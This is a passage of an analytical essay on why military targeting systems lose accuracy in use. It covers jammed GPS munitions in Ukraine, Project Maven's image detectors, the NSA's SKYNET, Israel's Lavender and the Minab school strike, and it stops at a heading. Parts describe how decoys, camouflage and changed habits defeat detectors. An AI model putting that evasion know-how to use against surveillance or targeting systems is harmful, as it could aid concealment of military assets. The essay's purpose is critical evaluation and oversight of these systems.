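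The GBU-39's guidance does not easily explain its strong record, since it also relies on satellites. The Ukrainian assessors credited its small surface area, which makes it hard for Russian systems to detect and intercept. That would help it survive air defences more than it would help it resist jamming. The record also covers only about its first half-year in Ukraine, and Excalibur had done well for longer. Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that were then effective to become less so within a year.

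The ground-launched version shows that the 90% figure is a poor guide to how the same bomb performs in other conditions. Defense One's *Another US precision-guided weapon falls prey to Russian electronic warfare, US says* (2024) reports that William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, partly blamed jamming for the failure of a new ground-launched weapon. Experts took him to mean this one. He also mentioned tactical and logistical problems, and said of soldiers who receive such a weapon that "they'll try it three times and then they just throw it aside". In March 2025, Reuters' *US long-range bombs headed to Ukraine as ATACMS supply dwindles* (2025) reported that an upgraded version was ready to ship. According to Ukrinform's *U.S. to resume shipments of long-range bombs to Ukraine*, the changes included stronger internal connections, and 19 test firings preceded the delivery.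 Range tests can detect loose connections without an adversary present.

A second, independent way to navigate seems to help. Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile uses GPS and also compares the ground below with a stored map, and Ukrainian officials consider it less vulnerable to jamming. Russia has had more success shooting it down. Ukraine also asked for old unguided rockets that scatter small bombs over a wide area, because they don't rely on a signal that can be jammed and don't need to be precise.

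Jamming has also affected Russian bombs. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine learned how to jam Russian bombs* (2025), an official with the developer of Lima, a Ukrainian jamming system, says it first made Russian glide bombs less accurate and then led Russia to stop bombing regional centres. The developer has an interest in making that claim. Russia responded by giving the bombs a longer range, and in April 2025 UNITED24 Media reported that it was also fitting them with 12-element antennas. Such an antenna can ignore signals from the direction of a jammer while still receiving signals from satellites elsewhere in the sky, although several jammers in different directions may defeat it. Euromaidan Press' *Constant contest* quotes Ukraine's commander-in-chief as confirming that jamming still diverted the bombs.

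The speed of repair matters because each side's advantage is brief. The improved JDAM arrived about three months after the original. By contrast, a senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that the United States did not respond to Ukraine's reports about Excalibur. An American official denied that bureaucracy had slowed repairs and said some took only hours or days, but gave no examples. The U.S. Army has been upgrading Excalibur to work better where GPS is contested. It also wants a longer-range shell that stays precise without GPS, but does not expect to field it until fiscal year 2030, according to Army Times' *General Atomics awarded US Army contract for extended-range artillery round*.

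Patt reports that Ukrainian drone units that could reprogram their own software had an "efficiency" of about 50%, while those that depended on companies struggled to reach 20%. He doesn't define efficiency, and units with their own programmers may also have had better pilots and equipment. The comparison suggests that fixing software quickly helps, but it doesn't measure how much a unit would gain by hiring a programmer.

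Jamming also varies with place and time. A powerful jammer is easy to find and destroy, so Russia had to move many of its best ones to the rear. By mid-2023 the United States was sending Ukraine maps of the jamming 32 times a day. Suppose a shell hits 60% of the time without jamming and 5% of the time with it. If jammers cover a tenth of the targets, the overall hit rate is 54.5%, and if they cover four fifths, the same shell's rate is 16%. A gunner with a current map can choose which of the two rates to use for each target, while the average over past shots is wrong for nearly every new shot.

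### Image recognition in unfamiliar conditions

An image detector can fail just as badly when no enemy is trying to defeat it. The best-known military example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines many kinds of intelligence and helps to plan strikes. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

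Bloomberg reported these figures in 2024, so they are weak evidence about the models in use at the end of 2026. It is also unclear what they measure, though it is probably not overall accuracy, which is nearly always high when targets are rare.

*Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of *Project Maven* (2026) by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, reports that models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Long after Maven was introduced in Ukraine, it still produced ten false detections per square kilometre. In a hypothetical area of 50 square kilometres with 100 real vehicles, a detector with 60% recall and that false detection rate would mark 60 vehicles and 500 other things. Its precision would be 11%, which is tolerable only if someone checks every mark before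 acting on it.

The book also contains evidence of improvement. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of Maven's detections in Somalia in 2017 were wrong, and that special operations troops at first disconnected the software. Later, during a live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. In another case, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking towards the site of an imminent drone strike. When the team ran the same video through Maven, it found him in less than a second. The average scores of 60% and 84% don't show that people and software miss different things. These cases are selected anecdotes, though, and nobody has published how often each kind occurs.

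When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's models were not suited to snow or tanks. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson explains that the Americans collected more satellite images and had companies retrain the models overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks trying to reach Kyiv. By May, the unit running Maven was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine, and on its busiest day it passed on 267. Retraining can correct for weather and terrain because they do not change in response to a new model.

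The models also had difficulty with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Ukraine's own attacks, rather than weather or deception, were filling the battlefield with these wrecks. If a detector marks a wreck as a working tank, forces waste weapons on it. Performative prediction describes the same mechanism, in which a detector supports more successful strikes and the remaining vehicles then look less like its training images.

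A US Air Force trial in 2021 produced an even larger failure. Developers had trained an experimental program on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* that the program was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. Nobody had tried to fool the program, and Simpson blamed the training data.

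He gave his figures as spoken approximations, without the number of test cases, but the combination is worrying. A model calculates its confidence from patterns it learned in training, and it may be unable to detect that a new viewing angle makes those patterns useless. A rule that officers act only on detections with at least 90% confidence might have removed few of the errors. The usual remedy is to train on more varied images, but images of Russian and Chinese missiles are much harder to collect than images of pedestrians. Developers therefore generate artificial images, which help only if they resemble what the sensor will record in use.

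An adversary could start by exploiting the conditions that produced Maven's low scores in bad weather and the Air Force's 25% figure, for example by moving launchers on foggy days. Neither result measures how well an adversary can deceive a detector.

### Decoys and camouflage

Camouflage lowers a detector's recall, and decoys lower its precision. Suppose an army has 20 launchers and its enemy's detector finds 80% of them. If the army adds 20 convincing dummies, the detector still marks 16 launchers but also marks 16 dummies, so its precision falls to 50%. If the army then hides its launchers well enough to halve recall, the detector marks eight launchers and 16 dummies, and two thirds of the weapons fired at its marks are wasted on dummies.

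Forces used decoys successfully long before image-recognition software. During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, Serbian troops built dummy tanks, guns and bridges, and pilots attacked some of them. NATO concluded after the war that its aircraft had hit 93 tanks. Newsweek reported in 2000 that US Air Force investigators who searched the ground had found only 14 destroyed tanks. The gap between 93 and 14 is a poor measure of how well the decoys worked, because the Serbs may have towed away damaged tanks and pilots can misjudge whether they hit a real one.

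In 2022 Ukrainian officials told reporters that wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. The copies existed, but the missile count comes from Ukraine, which wanted Russia to keep wasting missiles on them. The Russians who chose these targets were people looking at images, like the pilots over Kosovo, so the case shows that a cheap copy can fool a human analyst but not how software would have performed.

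Russia's use of car tyres is more directly relevant to software. Satellite photographs from 2023 show tyres covering the wings of bombers at Russian air bases. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from small drones. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings made it difficult for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. This is plausible, because researchers had already used patterned patches to hide aircraft from detectors in computer tests. Nobody has published field measurements, however, so it is unclear whether any missile or drone missed a bomber because of the tyres.

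The most direct recent account comes from Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian developer who directs the drone company Aero Center. He told Livingstone in 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front "because they are all still camouflaged". Livingstone writes that the Pentagon's figures for Maven support this, but those figures concern weather and visibility, not concealment. Matviyuk gave no count of targets, and a developer cannot easily know how many his drones missed. But his company builds such drones, so he had little commercial reason to understate what they can do.

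Matviyuk considers automatic targeting effective in large offensives, when vehicles move in the open. The tank column outside Kyiv was such a target, and it provided many of Maven's early training images in Ukraine. Surviving crews then have good reason to park under trees and nets. An army that tests a detector on the first weeks of an invasion is therefore testing it on the easiest cases, and the score will probably be too high for the months that follow.

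## Reported use of classifiers and databases to select people and places

Most public knowledge of software that helps armies choose people and buildings to attack comes from leaked documents and journalists' interviews with anonymous officers and officials. The governments involved dispute parts of these accounts or decline to comment, and none has published the data behind an accuracy figure. The leaked hit rates for guided shells in Ukraine came from people who watched where the shells landed, but watching a bomb hit a house does not show whether the man inside belonged to an armed group.

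Even the number of strikes that used such software is usually secret. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, that the number of American strikes in Iraq and Syria aided by Project Maven's algorithms is still classified. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where American forces introduced it in December 2017. Harm there rose afterwards, but the United States was also expanding its air campaign, so the software may have contributed little to the rise.

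Shabibi also describes a strike in the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the American raid on the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching the area had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. In a test of vehicle detection, this would count as a success because there was a vehicle, but a vehicle detector cannot determine whether the passengers are enemies.

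### SKYNET and phone records in Pakistan

In 2015 the news site The Intercept published slides from 2012 that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). They describe SKYNET, a program for finding al-Qaida couriers among about 55 million mobile phone users in Pakistan. It used records of calls and locations, not the content of conversations. Its features included overnight trips, visits to airports, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, and phones that only received calls. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

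The NSA had only seven known couriers on which to train its classifier. To test it, the agency left one courier out, trained the classifier on the others, and checked how highly the missing courier's phone ranked among randomly chosen phones. It treated the owners of the random phones as innocent. At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, the false positive rate was 0.18%. The rate fell to 0.008% when the NSA added phone numbers from earlier intelligence reports to the training data.

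Among 55 million people, those rates would produce 99,000 and 4,400 wrongly flagged phones. Even if Pakistan had 1,000 couriers and SKYNET caught half of them, about nine in ten of the phones it flagged at the lower rate would belong to someone else. The NSA's analysts may have looked only at the top of the ranking, where the results were probably better. The 500 highest-scoring phones included 21 the agency was already monitoring, compared with fewer than one expected by chance, which is evidence that the scores contained information. But the NSA may have been monitoring those phones because of the same habits that SKYNET measured, and monitoring a phone does not prove that its owner is a courier.

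The recall of 50% is much less certain than the false positive rates. If a classifier catches four couriers out of seven, its recall among all couriers could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 90%. These seven were also people the NSA had already identified, so they may have been more careless than the couriers it still hoped to find.

The slides name Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, as one of the people whom SKYNET ranked highly. Of the phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-scoring one was probably his. Another slide labels him a member of al-Qaida, which he denied. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and his job required him to travel to meet militants. The classifier may have correctly detected that he travelled and made calls like a courier, but a journalist with good sources does much the same for different reasons, which phone records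 do not show.

Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup (2016) brought the statistical weaknesses to wide attention in an Ars Technica article, *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*. They consulted Patrick Ball, a statistician who works on human rights cases, who objected that there were far too few known terrorists to train and test such a model, and that testing it on the same records used to train it would be worthless. Leaving one courier at a time out of the training data and testing on that courier partly answers the second objection, but not the first.

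The article's title is much harder to defend. Martin Robbins replied in The Guardian that the slides are about finding couriers, not choosing people to kill. An agency that hopes a courier will lead it to a commander has good reason to keep the courier alive. Michael Hayden, a former head of both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014, "We kill people based on metadata", meaning records such as who called whom. His statement shows that phone records contributed to some strikes, but no public document links a SKYNET score to a particular strike. Zaidan later sued the US government, claiming that it had put him on a kill list. In 2018 a federal judge dismissed his claim as speculation because being named in the slides did not show that he was on such a list.

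SKYNET also treated some attempts at evasion as suspicious, including switching a phone off and swapping SIM cards. This can work against fighters who take only the obvious precautions. A courier who learned of it could leave a phone switched on at home, where it would look like the phone of someone who rarely travels. A villager with unreliable electricity would still switch his phone off to save the battery. The NSA's test could not measure how people would adapt, because it used records from before anyone had reason to react to SKYNET.

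### Lavender and the 90% check

*Lavender* (2024), Yuval Abraham's article for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on anonymous interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They described a system that scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspects. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that 90% were right, after which the army let officers adopt its lists. Officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a name before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

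The staff checked only people whom Lavender had selected, so their 90% is an estimate of precision, not recall. If the sample was random and contained 300 people, the standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) = 0.017,

or 1.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 87% to 93%. If the same precision applied to all 37,000 names, between about 2,400 and 5,000 people were on the list by mistake. A check of 3,000 people would have narrowed the interval to between 89% and 91%. But this interval covers only the luck of which names the staff happened to draw, and the officers described several larger problems.

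One source who had worked with the army's data science team said that the developers used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Hamas governed Gaza, so public employees there had reasons to phone one another and Hamas officials. A model trained on civil defence workers' habits would tend to flag more people like them. If the staff who checked the model's results used the same loose definition, they would have counted a flagged rescue worker as correct.

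The threshold also changed. Officers told Abraham that the number of suspects depended on where the army set it, and that under a broader definition the system began to flag police officers and civil defence staff. The 90% figure applies only to the threshold in use when the staff did their check.

The war itself changed behavior that a classifier may have treated as suspicious. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, proposed a "target machine" that would use features such as changing phones every few months and moving house often. The features Lavender used are not publicly known. If they included these two, Israeli bombing and evacuation orders would have made much of Gaza's population look more suspicious by driving people from their homes.

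Even a correct score can lead to an attack on the wrong person. One officer said that people in Gaza change phones constantly during war, and may lose a phone or give it to a wife or friend. The army may then track the phone's new holder using a score based on its previous owner. According to the officers, the army also used a system called "Where's Daddy?" to detect when suspects entered their homes. Some strikes hit a family after the suspect had left, because nobody had checked again just before the attack.

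The table combines these problems in an invented example. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Added assumption | Share of attacks aimed at a militant |
|---|---|
| None: the result of the check applies to every attack | 90% |
| One in nine of the people counted as right were rescue workers or police, not militants | 80% |
| A lower threshold doubles the list, and half of the added names are right | 65% |
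| Displacement adds one wrong name for every ten on the list | 59% |
| One phone in ten now belongs to someone who is not a militant | 53% |

Each step lowers the figure by more than the sampling error of the original 90%, which was plus or minus 3.4 points. The real steps could be smaller or larger, and some wrong attacks would also miss the suspect because he was not at home. A larger sample at the start of the war would have measured only the first step, and only if the checkers had used a stricter definition.

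The Israeli military rejects the officers' account. In a statement to The Guardian, it called the system "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person is one. It also said that the database is not a list of people approved for attack and that analysts must examine each target independently.

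Some earlier remarks by Israeli officers fit Abraham's account better than they fit this denial. In a talk at Tel Aviv University in 2023, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described starting from known members of a group and using machine learning to find others, and said the military had done this in Gaza in 2021. He stressed that people made the decisions. The military therefore probably had a classifier of this general kind, but the talk does not confirm what Lavender did or how officers used it after October 2023.

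Even if Lavender is a database, it could be used to select targets, because a database can store a score and an officer can treat any entry as a reason to attack. The more important dispute is over how analysts reviewed the names. An independent examination could catch a wrongly listed rescue worker or a phone that had changed hands, but a 20-second check of whether the suspect was a man could not. Records of how long each review took and how often reviewers rejected a name would show which description is more accurate, but Israel has not published them.

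### An old record of a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026) puts the death toll at 157 or more. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that Airwars identified 123 of the dead as children, none older than 13. Iranian state media put the toll at 168. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although American officials have said the attack "correlated" with their strikes on a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base.

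The evidence about the building is much better than the evidence about Lavender because satellite images and public records can confirm it. The New York Times (2026) found that the school had once been part of the base and that a fence separated them by 2016. Later images showed that the school had three public entrances, a sports field marked on the asphalt, and walls painted blue and pink, and that the nearby watchtowers were gone. According to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, anyone could have found the school on the internet.

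People briefed on the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, had coded the building as military. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, then used this outdated information to create the target coordinates.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times, explains that at least one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. That tool had no link to the official target database, a system from the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times after 2019, but nobody corrected the entry.

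The Decoder also reports that the imagery was seven years old. That dates it to about 2019, at least three years after the fence went up, so the classification of the building as military was evidently older than the imagery. Requiring recent imagery for every target would help only if someone used the imagery to question the existing label.

The missile apparently worked as intended. Independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and that neither a stray missile nor the attack on the base caused the damage, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. They found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. The experts' conclusion about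 the point of impact fits the leaked account of the inquiry, since a precise weapon aimed at the location in an outdated entry will hit whatever is now there.

### Human error and reliance on AI

Early reports blamed people more than AI for the strike on a school in Iran. In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI models or other data-processing software caused the mistake, but that human error was more likely. Sources also told The Washington Post (2026) that the cause was probably an intelligence error. Albergotti (2026) blamed people outright in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The base had probably been on a list that Central Command compiled over decades, while AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti suggested that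 software that compared satellite images, or a simple internet search, could have prevented the strike.

Later reports put more emphasis on the targeting process and its software. In July, three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry, citing officials who knew its findings. According to Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), the failures they described were outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

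Bloomberg reported that the Maven Smart System had recommended the site of the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a person had made the final decision.

The two sets of reports conflict less than their headlines suggest. Analysts failed to correct the record, and officers then used software that relied on it. The reports disagree mainly about how much the software contributed. Albergotti's sources described the site as an old entry that AI had little to do with, while Bloomberg's said reliance on AI was one of the causes. Both could be right if Maven moved an old entry up the list for the opening day.

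Having a person make the final decision gives little protection if that person relies on the same record as the software. Suppose that Maven and an officer each detect 90% of wrong targets. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of wrong targets get past both. But if the officer only checks Maven's recommendation against the database it came from, the officer will miss almost every error that Maven misses, and close to 10% of wrong targets will get past both.

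The effect of speed is harder to judge. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that forces using Maven struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Spending ten minutes on recent images of each of 1,000 sites would have taken one analyst 167 hours, or a team of 20 a little over eight hours. Ten minutes would probably be enough to notice a playground, though not to resolve every doubtful case. Analysts also had years before the war to correct the entry. Speed on the day therefore cannot fully explain the error, but it may be why nobody caught it then.

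American targeting doctrine includes vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that vetting is optional and that it is unclear whether Central Command used it for Minab. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's office for protecting civilians, told Associated Press that staff cuts had stopped the office's work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other places that forces must not attack. People at the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date.

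The anonymous sources on both sides may have had reasons to favour one explanation, since blaming human error protects an expensive AI programme and blaming AI protects the analysts who did not update the entry and the commanders who did not have it checked. The officials who spoke in March also spoke before the inquiry had finished. The full report would help to resolve the matter, but in October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers were planning to withhold it until after the midterm elections, according to IBTimes UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026). The elections were on 3 November, and the Pentagon had still not released its findings when O'Connor's article appeared on 26 November.

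### How records go out of date

The Minab record was probably accurate when someone first entered it, and it did not become wrong through an adversary's deception. Iran had separated the school from the base years earlier, and the building was recognizable as a school from the outside.

A database of this kind can appear almost perfect and still contain many dangerous errors. Suppose that all its entries are correct at the start, and that one listed site in 10,000 becomes civilian each year. After ten years without updates, about one entry in 1,000 is wrong. Auditors who checked 300 entries at random would have a 74% chance of finding no errors. But an air force that struck 13,000 of the listed sites, the number of targets O'Connor gives for the first month of the war, would hit about 13 that had become civilian.

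The audit would be more useful if it focused on entries that nobody had confirmed for years and on sites where images or public listings suggested a change. This requires the database to record both when someone last confirmed a building's purpose and when someone last photographed it. In Minab, the last photograph was taken several years after the last confirmation.

Comparing one database with another is useful only if the two have separate origins. The New York Times reports that in 1999 the CIA mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because of outdated maps. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting air strike killed three Chinese citizens. No AI was involved, but the planners made the same mistake of treating an earlier agency's entry as a recent check.

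### Changes since the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, have since made dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Analysts also use more public information, and officers have stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

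These changes address the error in Minab, since a comparison with public information could have found the school's website. They also suggest that Maven was not reliably making such comparisons before the strike. The Pentagon has not published how many civilian sites the new checks find or miss, or how often analysts dismiss a warning. If most warnings are false, busy staff may start to ignore them.

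Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. This may be sensible, because software that could rewrite target records might also introduce errors. But a person has to enter each correction that Maven prompts, and the Minab record stayed wrong for years because nobody copied the analyst's note from one system to another.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that nobody checks the result after an operation. In his experience, unchallenged false assumptions often led to civilian deaths, and AI can repeat such mistakes faster. Checking afterwards would also show whether the new warnings work, but only for places that forces had already attacked.

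### The causes of change compared

SKYNET, Lavender and the Minab record involve different causes of change, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Case | Slow drift | Change caused by the user's actions | Deliberate change by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKYNET | Likely as phone habits change, but no public measurement | Possible after arrests or strikes, but no public measurement | Expected, since couriers had reason to hide, but the test did not measure it |
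| Lavender | Probably small over a few weeks | Officers described phones changing hands in the war, and bombing displaced most residents | Possible, but not the officers' main complaint |
| Minab | The building became a school years before the war | None needed to explain the error | None reported |

The leaked SKYNET figures come from a test and do not show how the classifier performed later. Officers who used Lavender described change during its use but did not quantify it. For Minab, satellite images give approximate dates for the change, but one case is not enough to calculate how common such errors are in the target database.

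Some of the most serious errors were present from the start. The NSA had only seven couriers to learn from when it ran its test, and if Lavender's developers counted rescue workers as operatives, the 90% figure was already too high when the staff calculated it. Refitting the model to newer data would repeat a labeling error like this unless somebody also changed the labels.

Regular updating would address the problem at Minab much better than the problem with Lavender. Buildings seldom change their use, so an entry that an analyst confirms in January will usually still be right in March. But in a city under bombardment, families may move several times and exchange phones within weeks, and each new strike can force them to move again. Immediately before acting on a phone's location, an army would need to check who is using the phone, even if it had just refitted the classifier.

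O'Connor cites an Axios report that by July the head of Central Command had told the White House and the Pentagon that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. As in the phone-records example, a second list would probably be less accurate than the first, even if Iran did nothing to hide its remaining forces.

An adversary could also adapt to the changes in targeting made after Minab. Public listings were good evidence about the school because nobody had created them to influence American targeting. If officers now remove buildings from a target list when they find a school's website or a painted playground, Iran has a reason to put false signs of civilian use on military sites. Analysts who suspect such deception may distrust real signs, which would put schools in danger again.

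## What testing before and during use can establish

Long before the strike on Minab, American rules on weapons that choose their own targets anticipated enemies who adapt. In November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 to make such weapons less likely to attack the wrong thing. The directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", as quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, and Michael Horowitz, who directed the office responsible, called the revision "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

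### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires realistic tests that give "sufficient confidence" that weapons will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The requirement applies to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The document includes jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. Testers must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data.

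The directive does not give a number for sufficient confidence or specify how many countermeasures a test should include, so a weapon could pass whether it was tested against one kind of jammer or twenty.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. A modified version needs new approval if its expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials considered. Read literally, this rule applies only when developers change the weapon. If only the enemy changes, a separate duty applies to monitor the weapon's operating environment and test again when necessary. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need senior approval, but the duties to test and monitor still apply.

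It is less clear whether the directive covers software that only recommends targets. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons whose software points out possible targets to an operator or ranks them. It therefore covers a missile launcher with such software built in, but apparently not a separate program that scores phone users or lists buildings for an officer to approve.

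*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that officials still apply the policy to the drone or missile and overlook the software that commands it. It proposes counting any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon. CSIS expects this definition to cover every software agent whose actions can lead to a death, but it would still leave out a program whose recommendations an officer has to approve. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* goes further, reporting that the directive contains no specific testing protocols for AI. That claim is too strong for AI inside a weapon but about right for a separate targeting program.

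President Trump ordered an update on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and required annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued for tighter definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. News coverage up to early December does not appear to mention a new version, though the Pentagon may have issued one without publicity.

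Trump's memorandum tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires rigorous testing and gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 puts more weight on speed. NOTUS quotes its aim of "becoming an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". Faster adoption could speed up repairs to a model that an enemy has learned to evade, but it also leaves less time to test whether the repairs work.

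### Who checks the tests

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, is supposed to judge weapons independently of the people who build and buy them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut staff and any work the law did not require. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that its civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. Hegseth called the lost functions redundant and estimated the change would save $300 million a year.

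The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that after the cuts, the remaining staff had to oversee more programs, or programs in fields they did not know. According to Breaking Defense, electronic warfare, which includes jamming, was one of the fields where expertise was lost. Staff told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They have an interest in the size of their own office, but GAO agreed that the cuts limit how many weapons the office can examine and how closely.

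The test office had 173 programs on its oversight list in May 2025, and officials later removed 90. Some had ended or merged, and officials decided that others no longer needed oversight. Military Times (2026) reports that in February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 programs on a fast track for new weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests whichever track a program uses. But the test office approves test plans only for major programs and others on its list, so the services largely judge their own tests for the remaining programs.

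Oversight of AI is also thin. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) describes another GAO report, which found that the Pentagon's division for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. As of April, the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan for responsible AI. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reports that the projects GAO surveyed included software for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage, and that officials admitted AI projects did not always follow the department's guidelines closely.

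Outsiders will find it harder to check any of this because the Pentagon has ended its public reports on weapons testing (Terrill, August 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). They can compare Excalibur's 97% reliability in its 2014 test with its later record in Ukraine only because the test office published a summary.

### Tests with a live opponent

In the best operational tests, soldiers use the system against an opposing force that is trying to beat it. This can reveal problems that testing on stored images would not. For example, an operator may be unable to tell a decoy from a launcher on a small screen, or a crew may take so long to enter coordinates that the target drives away.

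The number of trials limits what such a test can establish. If a weapon works in all 30 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at the usual 95% confidence. More trials narrow that range only for the opponent the weapon faced. Firing 300 shells against one model of jammer gives a precise estimate of how the shell performs against that model, but provides only one sample of how it performs against different jammers.

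Opposing forces in tests work under constraints that an enemy does not have. They may have only two weeks on a range, safety rules to follow, and commanders who want the exercise to end on time. An enemy may have a year and a captured weapon to study. Repeated tests help because the opposing force can learn between rounds. GAO recommended in December 2025 that the Pentagon's test policies require repeated testing with continuing input from users.

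A red team is a group assigned to defeat the system. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt does not prove that the system is secure, because the team may have lacked imagination or time, as happened with many image-classifier defences that later attacks defeated. Red-team results also cannot be used to estimate the error rate in ordinary use, because the team looks for the worst cases rather than typical ones.

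Red-teaming can help estimate how long a system will remain reliable. If three teams with no inside knowledge each needed about a month to evade a detector, a commander would be unwise to rely on an accuracy figure that is several months old. Planners could also keep a red team working on the detector throughout a campaign, to have some chance of finding a way to evade it before the enemy does. The team would probably still miss responses that don't involve the algorithm, such as moving a headquarters into a hospital.

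### How many cases to audit

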